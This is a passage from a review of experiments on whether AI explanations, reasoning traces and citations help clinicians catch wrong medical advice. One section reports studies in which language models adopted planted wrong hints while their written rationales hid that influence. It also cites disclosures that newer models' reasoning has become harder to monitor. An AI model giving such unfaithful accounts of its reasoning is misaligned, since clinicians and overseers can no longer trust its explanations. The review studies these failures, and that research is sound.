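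The participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting narrowing of the airways) was a cause. They assessed two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

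Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how much the AI changed their accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased models lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy far more than the standard model raised it. According to The Hospitalist, the drop came mainly from lower specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed a disease the patient did not have.

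Clinicians who saw the biased models' heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who saw only the predictions, with a confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. At the upper end of that interval, the heat maps could have recovered nearly two thirds of the loss caused by the biased models, but not all of it. The experiment also gives no sign that the maps made over-reliance worse. Clinicians with heat maps did better on average with both kinds of model, though by margins that chance could explain.

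The result is discouraging mainly because the clue was so obvious. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the biased models' maps highlighted only areas unrelated to the disease, and that the researchers had expected participants to notice. These maps appear to have been faithful but implausible, like a map that highlights the word "portable" on an X-ray, and that combination ought to be the most useful warning an explanation can give.

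Some clinicians may not have known how to read the warning. Jabbour thinks clinicians have to understand what heat maps represent in general as well as what a particular one shows. Others may have understood the warning and still kept the diagnosis, since an 80-year-old with respiratory failure may well have pneumonia.

### Unsafe doses in intensive care

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) recorded where 19 intensive care physicians looked while treating a mannequin in a simulation suite. The physicians examined the mannequin and reviewed the chart. An experimenter playing a nurse then asked how much intravenous fluid and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) to give over the next hour. After they answered, a large screen displayed an AI's recommended doses, and the physicians could keep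 or change their own.

The researchers invented the recommendations and made some of them unsafe. Each recommendation appeared with four explanations: similar cases from the training data, predicted mortality, the importance of each measurement, and the difference in estimated value between treatment options.

| | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Fixations on the AI screen | 704 | 962 |
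| Fixations on the explanations | 75 | 94 |
| Gap between final fluid dose and the AI's (ml per hour) | 171 | 155 |
| Gap between final vasopressor dose and the AI's (micrograms per kg per minute) | 0.04 | 0.30 |

The physicians looked significantly more at the AI screen when the advice was unsafe, so they evidently noticed something odd. Nearly all the extra attention went to the recommendation. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that explanations did not appear to protect the physicians from unsafe advice, but they also calculate that 19 people were too few to detect a difference in attention to the explanations. Fixations on the explanations rose by a quarter, compared with 37% for the whole screen. Ud Din and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they cite this experiment as showing that physicians do not look more at explanations when advice is unsafe.

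The physicians seem to have resisted the unsafe vasopressor advice, because their final doses stayed far from the AI's. The fluid result is harder to interpret. Their final fluid doses were as close to the unsafe amounts as to the safe ones, but even before seeing the AI's advice, a physician's fluid dose differed from the group's average by 217 ml per hour. With doses already varying that much, an unsafe amount may not have stood out.

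No group saw the recommendations without explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations changed any dose. It does show that clinicians' opinions are a poor guide to what they use. The physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness overall, but rated the similar cases only 1.4. Yet the similar cases drew the most attention of the four explanations relative to the space they took up, about six times what chance would predict. Physicians' ratings didn't match how much they had looked at any of the four.

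### Compliance in Pavia

Ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, agreed with an AI in 86% of their assessments even though half of its predictions were wrong. The experiment, reported in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, used records of patients who came to the emergency department with COVID-19. The AI predicted whether each patient needed a hospital bed or could recover at home.

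Five of the clinicians specialised in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine. Each assessed ten patients, and the predictions were right for the first five and wrong for the last five. For every patient, they saw the records and three explanations: a SHAP list of contributions, a small decision tree from a method called AraucanaXAI, and a Bayesian network, an interpretable model that links the patient's features by probabilities. They rated each explanation and then said whether they agreed with the prediction.

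Ud Din and colleagues report the 86% as compliance on the misclassified cases, but it covers all the cases. The rate for wrong predictions can only be estimated roughly. Of 100 assessments, 86 ended in agreement, and at most 50 of those concerned correct predictions. Clinicians therefore agreed with at least 36 of the 50 wrong predictions, or 72%. This figure is more striking because the clinicians knew that some of the predictions were wrong.

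The study is still weak evidence that explanations cause over-reliance, because no clinician assessed the patients without seeing explanations. Clinicians might have agreed just as often with a prediction alone. The order of the predictions also favoured agreement. The researchers showed the five correct predictions first so that early errors would not turn clinicians against the AI, but this also gave clinicians reason to trust it before they saw an error.

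The standard of correctness was also uncertain, because a prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what doctors had decided during the pandemic. Two clinicians who thought aloud during the experiment found the misclassified patients much harder to judge. One spent longer looking at these patients' records, but both still agreed with nine of the ten predictions. Many of these patients were probably borderline, and agreeing that a borderline patient could go home is a smaller lapse than accepting a clear error.

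The SHAP explanations matched the model's output in all 50 cases, and the decision tree explanations matched it in 48. The clinicians still accepted most of the model's errors.

### When explanations helped

The October 2026 brain-scan trial in *The Lancet Digital Health* had more favourable results. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 50 expert radiologists and 75 novices, including trainees and physicians from other fields, looked for bleeding in 50 head CT scans. They worked without AI, with a prediction alone, and with a prediction plus marks on the scan. The AI's advice was wrong for 20% of the scans.

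Rejecting correct advice reduced performance more than accepting wrong advice did, partly because correct recommendations outnumbered wrong ones by four to one. Still, clinicians using the AI did worse overall than the AI alone.

Correct advice with marks on the scan multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). If readers were right on 80% of scans unaided, their accuracy would rise to about 88%. Yesil concludes that the marks helped clinicians overcome their reluctance to accept correct advice. This comparison can't establish that, because its baseline is no AI rather than correct advice without marks. It also excludes cases where the advice was wrong. Readers, especially novices, rated predictions with marks as slightly more useful than predictions without them.

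Other experiments compare advice given with and without explanations. Jackson and colleagues identify two in which explanations improved clinicians' performance by making them more likely to accept correct advice. One is the X-ray experiment with 223 physicians, in which annotations helped the non-radiologists. The other, by Senoner and colleagues, used heat maps.

Explanations have also lowered trust in wrong advice, as the argument for them requires. Jackson and colleagues cite two studies in which clinicians trusted an AI less after it explained a wrong answer. In one, mental health professionals used an AI meant to help prevent suicide, and the other concerned automated COVID-19 diagnosis. These results support the third premise more directly than the fourth because they are about trust rather than reliance.

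Some encouraging studies never tested wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, and acknowledges that errors could have changed the result. In this design, an explanation that only made clinicians more compliant would appear to improve accuracy. Jackson and colleagues list it as a study in which accuracy rose and trust fell, so clinicians may have trusted the advice less while using it better. Chanda and colleagues found that explanations raised accuracy in a dermatology experiment, but average accuracy does not separate cases with correct advice from cases with wrong advice.

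However, Jackson and colleagues count three studies in which explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. One tested chest X-ray diagnosis and another the choice of antidepressants. The third is Senoner and colleagues' study again. It appears to be the source of the lung lesion result that Hatherley and colleagues cite as evidence that heat maps helped radiologists overrule wrong advice. The two accounts conflict, so the count of three is somewhat uncertain.

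The largest experiment on this question that Ud Din and colleagues found compared groups of radiologists, 92 in all, who made 2,760 decisions. Neither heat maps alone nor heat maps with numerical attributes reduced the radiologists' acceptance of wrong suggestions. The reviewers left this experiment out of their counts because people had designed the explanations by hand, but that matters less for studying how clinicians react than for studying faithfulness. In another experiment, with only six clinicians, explanations based on medical concepts and typical examples raised confidence in wrong predictions as well as right ones.

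On balance, the evidence that explanations make clinicians more likely to accept correct advice is stronger than the evidence that they help clinicians reject wrong advice. Greater acceptance of correct advice may be worth having, because under-reliance can cause more errors than over-reliance. Hospitals would have much less evidence to justify buying an explanation feature as protection against the AI's mistakes.

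### Checking the answer or trusting its source

Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that these results are mixed because people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against what they expect to gain from it. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes the team's five studies, in which 731 participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. How much participants over-relied on the AI depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use and how much money was at stake.

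A maze shows why the effort of checking an answer matters. Finding a route through a large maze may take minutes, but anyone can trace a marked route in seconds and see whether it runs into a wall. This makes the marked route a useful explanation. A paragraph justifying the route in general terms would not help, because the reader would have to solve the maze to find out whether it was true. Fok and Weld similarly argue that explanations help only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer.

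In a simplified form, checking is worthwhile if

effort of checking < chance the advice is wrong × chance the check reveals it × cost of the error

Suppose a doctor thinks the AI is wrong in one case in ten, a check would reveal half of its errors, and avoiding an error is worth 40 minutes of work. Checking is then worth up to 0.1 × 0.5 × 40 = 2 minutes. If a check takes three minutes, the doctor will accept the advice unchecked. An explanation that cuts the check to one minute makes checking worthwhile.

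But the explanation may also affect how often the doctor expects errors. If a detailed list of reasons makes the AI seem competent, and the doctor therefore expects an error in only one case in 50, the check is worth just 24 seconds and the doctor skips it. The same explanation has made checking easier and made it seem less necessary. If an explanation doesn't make checking easier, its only effect is to make the AI seem competent, and it does this equally whether the advice is right or wrong.

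#### Puzzles and logic questions

Cohen, Kraus and colleagues (2026) found results that fit this account in experiments with volunteers, most of whom had a scientific or technical background. According to SmarterArticles, one task used visual puzzles in which people choose the shape that completes a pattern, and another used questions from the US law school admission test about the logic of short passages. Some volunteers saw the AI's answer with an explanation written by a language model, and others saw it with a probability that it was right.

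The table shows how often volunteers answered correctly. The two figures for logic questions with right advice are calculated from the reported totals and the AI's 60% accuracy on all logic questions.

| Task | Support | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Probability | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| Visual puzzles | Written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Logic questions | Probability | about 55% | 35.0% |
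| Logic questions | Written explanation | about 89% | 47.5% |

On the puzzles, people with explanations did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, as one would expect if they took the explanation mainly as a sign that the AI was competent. On the logic questions, they did better whether the AI was right or wrong. Readers can check a claim about a passage against the passage itself, but to check a verbal account of a visual pattern, they first have to translate it back into shapes, which may take as much effort as solving the puzzle.

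The groups were small, with 20 people in each puzzle condition. Differences in how often people recovered from the AI's errors on the puzzles narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055). The researchers called the pattern a "Persuasion Paradox" in the first version of their paper but dropped the phrase when they revised it. The model and the style of explanation also changed between the tasks, so ease of checking may not be the only reason the results differed.

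In another of their experiments, 27 people answered each puzzle three times. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% with the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, either written or a heat map. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the AI's answer, but rose when they saw the explanation. This is the clearest sign that an explanation can make people more confident without making them more accurate. However, the explanation always came last, and people may grow surer of an answer each time they give it.

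#### Scrambling the reasons

A more direct test would keep the advice the same and replace the explanation with nonsense. If clinicians respond to the nonsense as they do to the real explanation, the explanation's content isn't influencing them. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a test. The researchers scrambled the explanation for a recommended insulin dose by shuffling the pairings of patient features and their contributions, and experts removed any combination that might make sense in a rare case. Clinicians, who were not told that the explanation was faulty, then chose doses for ten cases without the AI, with the AI's dose, and with both the dose and the scrambled explanation.

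The researchers scored the AI's influence by combining the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence. Measuring them separately would be better for this question, because it would distinguish clinicians who noticed something wrong with the explanation, and chose the same dose with less confidence, from those who were misled into choosing a worse dose.

### How well the account fits the medical evidence

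If this account is right, explanations should help clinicians reject wrong advice in tasks where they can use the explanation to check the answer, but not in tasks where it only describes how the AI reached that answer.

| Task | What the explanation lets the reader check | Effect on wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Causes of respiratory failure, with heat maps | Whether the model looked at the lungs, not whether they are diseased | No significant protection |
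| Doses in intensive care | Little, because most of the explanations rest on the AI's own estimates | Unknown, as everyone saw explanations |
| Hospital admission in Pavia | Whether the listed facts match the record, not what the patient needs | Unknown, as everyone saw explanations |
| Scans, with the 92 radiologists | Whether the highlighted area looks abnormal | No reduction in over-reliance |

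Jabbour and colleagues' experiment fits this account. A heat map that highlights the bones can reveal that the model is unreliable, but the clinician must still read the X-ray and the laboratory results to find out whether the patient has pneumonia. The map should at least have stopped the model from seeming competent. It did not, which suggests that many clinicians responded more to the presence of a map than to what it showed.

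The intensive care and Pavia experiments are compatible with the account but hardly test it. Physicians cannot verify that a recommended dose is the best one for the next hour by reading a mortality estimate from the same AI. Those who avoided unsafe vasopressor doses probably relied on what they already knew about safe ranges. In Pavia, clinicians could compare the SHAP list with the patient's record, which would expose a typing error but not a poor judgement about who needs a bed.

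The experiment with 92 radiologists is the hardest to reconcile with the account. Radiologists can check a highlighted area at a glance, so heat maps should have reduced over-reliance, but they did not. One possibility is that heat maps save little effort because radiologists would look at the suspicious area anyway. Another is that seeing whether an area looks abnormal does not tell radiologists what the abnormality is. If they disagree about whether a shadow is malignant, pointing to it does not help them decide. Both possibilities are reasonable, but since the account can so easily be adjusted to fit a contrary result, it needs tests that directly measure the effort of checking.

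Marking suspected disease on a scan should protect against an AI's false alarms much better than against the disease it misses. When an AI wrongly reports bleeding in the brain and marks a spot, the radiologist can look at the spot and see that there is no bleed. When the AI misses a bleed, it marks nothing, and the radiologist can only check by searching the entire scan. The absence of a mark may even discourage that search, as seems to have happened to the breast-screening readers who overlooked cancers that the AI had missed. An experiment that combines both errors into one rate of over-reliance would hide this difference.

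#### Expertise

Expertise affects how easily a clinician can check an answer and how easily they can work it out themselves. A clinician with little relevant knowledge cannot check the explanation, and a specialist may need no help to reach the answer. Explanations should most help people in between, such as an emergency physician who would recognise a bleed when someone points to it but might not find it alone.

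The X-ray experiment with 223 physicians supports this, because the physicians who benefited had enough training to judge a marked area but less practice than radiologists at finding such areas themselves. In the brain-scan trial, the perceived usefulness of the marks also increased more among novices than among experts.

Clinicians' knowledge seems to matter more when the advice is doubtful. Jackson and colleagues describe a chest X-ray experiment in which explanations helped experts when the AI was uncertain, but did not help non-experts. This fits the mixed reactions of the less experienced staff whom Wysocki and colleagues interviewed. Non-experts may therefore gain most from explanations when the advice is right and be least able to use them when it is wrong, and they often can't tell whether it is right.

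In the Pavia results, by contrast, clinicians with more years of experience agreed with the AI more often. The three who were familiar with AI agreed with 70 to 80% of the predictions, whereas the two who were sceptical about it agreed with 90%. With only ten clinicians, any of these differences could be due to chance, but they raise the possibility that knowing how such software fails protects clinicians in a way that medical experience and general scepticism do not. However, Jackson and colleagues found no study in which knowledge of AI improved clinicians' decisions, and one in which it was linked to worse performance.

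## Written reasoning and citations from language models

Physicians prefer language models that display reasoning and sources, but there is little evidence that this text helps them reject wrong advice. In one randomised experiment, radiologists were more accurate with step-by-step reasoning than with a diagnosis alone, yet they followed wrong diagnoses about equally often with either. In another experiment, physicians usually gave up their own correct answer when they thought a citation supported a wrong one. The text can also omit factors that influenced the model's answer, so even a good argument for the advice may not show how the model produced it.

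### What "traceable reasoning" can mean

"Traceable reasoning" can mean a reasoning trace, a short rationale written after the answer, a list of tool calls, or links to sources. Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, describe a case that helps distinguish these. A 24-year-old woman with poorly controlled asthma has had palpitations for an hour, with a regular pulse of 194. Adenosine is the usual first drug for her heart rhythm, but it can narrow the airways of people with asthma. A language model without tools recommended adenosine. When the same model worked as an agent, able to run searches, calculators and image analysis, it looked up adenosine in asthma and changed its recommendation to verapamil, the correct answer.

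| Form | What it might contain here | What the doctor can check | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | Adenosine considered, asthma noted, verapamil chosen | Whether the patient has asthma, and whether each step follows | Whether these steps produced the answer |
| Rationale written afterwards | One sentence on adenosine and asthma | Whether the medical claim is true | How the model arrived at verapamil |
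| List of tool calls | A search on adenosine's safety in asthma, with the results | Whether the search took place and what it found | Why the model ran it and how it used the results |
| Links to sources | A 2015 US guideline on such heart rhythms | Whether the guideline warns against adenosine in patients like this one | Whether the guideline influenced the answer |

The list of tool calls is the firmest evidence of what happened, because it records actions, whereas the trace and the rationale are text the model writes. However, many products do not show the full record. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* notes that users often see a summary by a smaller model, or only status labels such as "analysing". Yan and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3, already an older model, because newer ones hid the tool calls and intermediate steps from users.

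### Whether the text includes what moved the answer

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions for a faithful reasoning trace. The answer must depend on the stated steps, and the trace must include every important influence on the answer, though not every calculation. The paper also calls for sound logic, although it accepts that a faithful trace of bad reasoning would contain bad reasoning.

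Traces fail these conditions in several ways. Some contain an arithmetic error that the model corrects without comment before the final answer. Others describe a method the model did not use, or used only in part. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, its reply described carrying digits, the method taught in school. Measurements inside the model showed that it had also used a stored pattern for adding numbers of about that size.

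The failure that matters most to clinicians is an explanation that omits something that influenced the model's answer. Researchers usually test for this by asking a question twice, the second time with a suggested answer added. The explanation fails if the model switches to the suggested answer and the explanation never mentions the suggestion. In an earlier test that Barez and colleagues cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

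In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, using models current in 2025.

| Model | Correct without a hint | Correct with a wrong hint | Chose the hinted wrong answer | Explanations that mentioned the wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 27% | 74% | Almost none |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 17% | 80% | 51% |
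| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 15% | 85% | Almost none |

The hints stated outright which option was correct, and a model trained to follow instructions may reasonably treat that as information from the user. Leaving the hint out of the rationale is still a problem. Suppose a referral letter wrongly suggests pneumonia, and the model adopts that diagnosis but lists only the fever and the cough in its rationale. The doctor seems to have two independent opinions, but the model took its diagnosis from the letter.

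Afolabi and colleagues also asked each model for up to five reasons, each tied to a quotation from the question. They then hid one quotation at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer, which they interpret as a sign that many reasons were added after the fact. The same result could also occur if the reasons were redundant. If a patient has a fever, a cough and a shadow on the X-ray, a doctor who used all three to diagnose pneumonia could still do so with any one of them hidden. The researchers accept that hiding one step at a time gives only a lower bound on how much the steps matter.

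The paper also reports from this test that deletions improved answers more often than they harmed them. This is misleading because it compares the rate of improvement among a few wrong answers (8 to 14 per model) with the rate of harm among the many right ones. Average accuracy fell by 1 to 5 percentage points when the researchers hid quotations, so the deletions did more harm than good overall.

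*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that correct answers to clinical questions often came with less faithful explanations than incorrect answers did. Redundant clues may also contribute to this, since models tend to get a question right when several clues support the same answer. A doctor can't infer from a model's accuracy that its explanations reflect how it reached its answers.

Results also depend heavily on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The paper also cites evidence that models trained to reason at length are substantially more faithful than others. Barez and colleagues cite other researchers who warn that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness.

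The best defence of these explanations comes from a different test, which measures whether they help an observer predict what the model would do if the case changed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that they do for leading models in seven domains. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that they did not help when models explained unusual behaviour or mistakes on open-ended prompts. It attributes the difference to the earlier study's use of tables of data. If that is right, a model's explanation of a risk estimate based on laboratory values may be more useful than its explanation of an answer it gave in a long conversation about a patient.

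Reasoning text from the newest models may be harder to rely on. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, cite disclosures by OpenAI about GPT-6 Astra and by Google DeepMind about Gemini 4 that these models have become harder to monitor through their reasoning. They also find that no leading developer reports all the measures needed to track this. The disclosures concern general oversight rather than medical questions. For medical questions, *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in current evaluation.

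Many developers of medical AI still treat a model's written reasoning as an accurate account of how it reached its answer. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 on step-by-step reasoning. Of the 35 about medicine, 14 had central claims that depended on the written reasoning being faithful.

### Which reasoning physicians prefer

Yan and colleagues gave 315 cases to o3 with tools, o3 without tools, and GPT-4o, which answered without a reasoning trace. All the cases included images, and most came from exams and textbooks. Three physicians, who did not know which model was which, compared the two o3 traces and ranked the three final answers by how willing they would be to adopt them.

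The physicians preferred the trace with tools in 84% of cases, and in 90% of those about treatment. They ranked its answer first in 49% of cases, compared with 32% for o3 without tools and 19% for GPT-4o. They ranked its answer first 58% of the time when they had preferred the trace with tools, but in 1 case out of 50 when they had rejected it. This strong link does not establish that a good trace makes physicians want to follow the answer, because the same physician judged both and could have viewed the trace more favorably because they approved of the answer.

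When physicians preferred the agent's trace, the most common reason was its citations of literature and guidelines (45% of cases), followed by its references to specific parts of the image and its visible self-correction. When they rejected the trace, they usually complained that it was circular, with repeated searches that made it long and tiresome to read. In 15 of those 50 cases, the model had found relevant evidence but misapplied it.

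Yan and colleagues also compared the rankings with whether the answers were correct. The counts below are derived from the paper's figures. "Trust" means that a physician ranked the answer first.

| | o3 with tools | o3 without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 315 | 110 | 70 |
| Correct and trusted | 105 | 33 |
| Wrong but trusted | 49 | 67 |
| Trust matched correctness | 83% | 67% |

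The answers that physicians ranked first were correct more often when they came from the agent, though about a third of the agent's were still wrong. Ranking exaggerates this problem because one answer has to come first even when all three are bad. In a clinic, a doctor could reject every answer, order another test or ask a colleague, so the 49 wrong answers ranked first do not mean that physicians would have mistreated 49 patients.

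The comparison also can't isolate the effect of showing the reasoning, because the tools changed the answers as well as the reasoning, and the agent was right more often. Physicians might have preferred its answers almost as much if the reasoning had been hidden.

### Decisions with written explanations

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of the explanation. The researchers randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups, and each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group had no AI. The other three each received GPT-4's advice in a different form: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

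| Advice | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed the AI's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was correct. Radiologists with step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those with the diagnosis only (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the AI's errors. The last column supports this conclusion only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list of five diagnoses. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step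 reasoning and 30.6% of the time with the diagnosis only.

Much of the gain may have come from better advice, since asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made it more accurate. To remove this advantage, the researchers looked only at cases where the AI was equally right or wrong in every format. Accuracy was then 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with the diagnosis only, and the reasoning had no significant effect. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this check discards the cases in which the format could matter most. Step-by-step reasoning also kept its advantage after a statistical adjustment for the AI's correctness, so it may still have a modest benefit, mostly by making people more likely to accept correct advice.

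Whether the reasoning was correct seems to have mattered little. When the AI's diagnosis was right, radiologists followed it 91% of the time if the step-by-step reasoning was correct and 94% of the time if it was flawed. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a similar result from Umerenkov and colleagues, in which explanations from a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

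Training does not reliably protect physicians from bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary references. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

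Physicians given the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14.0 points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the score weights all six cases equally and the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the adjusted difference in those cases was about 28 points. Scores were lower even though consulting the AI was optional. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted it.

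Like the mammography experiment, the trial compared incorrect advice with correct advice, so not all of the gap is harm from the errors. As Sánchez points out, the trial also had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the damage without preventing it. All participants saw the same kind of text, so the trial shows how vulnerable physicians are to a language model's errors but not whether the reasoning made them more vulnerable.

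Physicians can also fail to benefit from a model that is usually right. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 while they worked through written cases. Sánchez reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little. They may have written weak prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

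### Persuasion and the effort of checking

The case for written reasoning is that doctors already explain decisions to one another in prose, which can express things a heat map can't, such as that a symptom began before the patient took a drug. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) found that physicians' scepticism often arose when a language model offered a diagnosis without showing the evidence for it. In one case, the model recommended a large volume of fluid for a patient who had developed a kidney injury after heart failure, although that much fluid can be dangerous for a failing heart. If a written rationale had given dehydration as the cause of the kidney injury, a doctor could have checked that claim against the record and found the mistake.

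*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, a paper from November 2026, argues that the familiar form also makes the text risky. Phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" resemble a person thinking, which makes the software seem able to take over a judgement. People defer to it when they also believe that it knows more than they do, since resembling a person is not enough to be trusted with calculating a dose. Claims that AI outperforms doctors encourage this belief. Users may then assume that a model that does well on one narrow task is competent at others.

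The paper concludes that developers should stop asking models to give users reasons for their outputs. It makes a conceptual argument and reports no new experiment, and its recommendation goes further than the evidence. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists who read step-by-step reasoning were no more likely to follow wrong diagnoses than those who saw hardly any explanation. But the argument fits their finding that flawed reasoning was about as convincing as correct reasoning.

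Sánchez objects, more practically, that checking a fluent diagnostic argument takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis independently. Sánchez presents this as an untested hypothesis, and whether it holds probably depends on the claim being checked. A doctor can confirm in seconds that the woman with palpitations has asthma, but not that a patient's symptoms fit one disease better than another.

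Written explanations also take time to read. The step-by-step explanations in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the diagnosis-only output. At 240 words a minute, the difference adds about half a minute per case, not counting time spent checking the explanation. *AI Consilium* describes a later trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. The experiment with 22 general practitioners found that the format of the text also affects how hard it is to use.

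### Whether citations support the answer

A citation should make an answer easier to check, because the doctor can compare the answer with a passage from a guideline or textbook. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with CORA, an assistant that answers questions using retrieved passages on skin disease. Each of 46 physicians first answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer, rated whether each cited passage supported it, and could change their own answer.

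Three physicians rated the citations for each of 192 questions. By majority vote, at least one citation supported the answer for 80.2% of the questions, but only 60.6% of individual citations did. These figures may be higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers included only the questions for which CORA classified the evidence it found as sufficient, which were fewer than half of the original set.

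A supportive citation was a useful but imperfect sign that an answer was correct. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters considered a citation supportive and 65.8% of the rest. These percentages imply that 24 of its answers were wrong and that 11 of those had supportive citations, so a doctor who used citations to screen for errors would have missed nearly half of them.

A language model can cite a source accurately and still give bad advice. For example, a guideline passage that recommends adenosine for a fast heart rhythm appears to support giving the drug to a woman with palpitations and asthma, unless her doctor notices that the passage does not cover patients with asthma.

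Physicians' average accuracy rose from 70.8% when they answered alone to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answer and sources. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Some of the change may have come from a second look at the questions. No group saw CORA's answers without citations. The results differed sharply depending on whether the physician considered at least one citation supportive.

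| First answers | Physician's final decision | At least one citation judged supportive | None judged supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right | Adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | Kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians who read the passages and found no support for a wrong answer almost always resisted it, which is how citations are meant to work. When they thought they saw support, they gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases. That is a small number of cases, and the researchers did not vary the quality of the citations, so the cause is uncertain. Physicians already persuaded by CORA's answer may have judged the passages more generously, despite instructions to rate them separately from the answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest experiments that pair right and wrong answers with passages that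 support them, contradict them or only cover the same topic.

Participants in this experiment had to rate every cited passage, with the relevant sentences already highlighted, so it doesn't measure how often clinicians open sources when they don't have to. The nearest figure is for the general public. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI-written search summaries click through to a source. Clinicians have more reason to check than someone searching at home, but less time per question.

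Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which people without relevant expertise trusted a language model's answers more when the answers included citations, even randomly chosen ones. If clinicians respond in the same way, citations would increase their trust in both correct and incorrect answers, even if they never opened the sources. Hospitals could measure part of this risk by using usage logs to count how often staff open a source before acting on an answer.

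## Designs that make clinicians check the advice

Without explaining AI advice, developers can try to make clinicians check it by changing when it appears or what appears beside it. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), in which cues about the reliability of each recommendation raised physicians' diagnostic scores by 7.6 percentage points. The evidence for better-known designs is weaker. Ud Din and colleagues count two of them as the only safety successes in medical imaging, but clinicians had no wrong recommendations to reject in either experiment.

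### Asking for the clinician's judgement first

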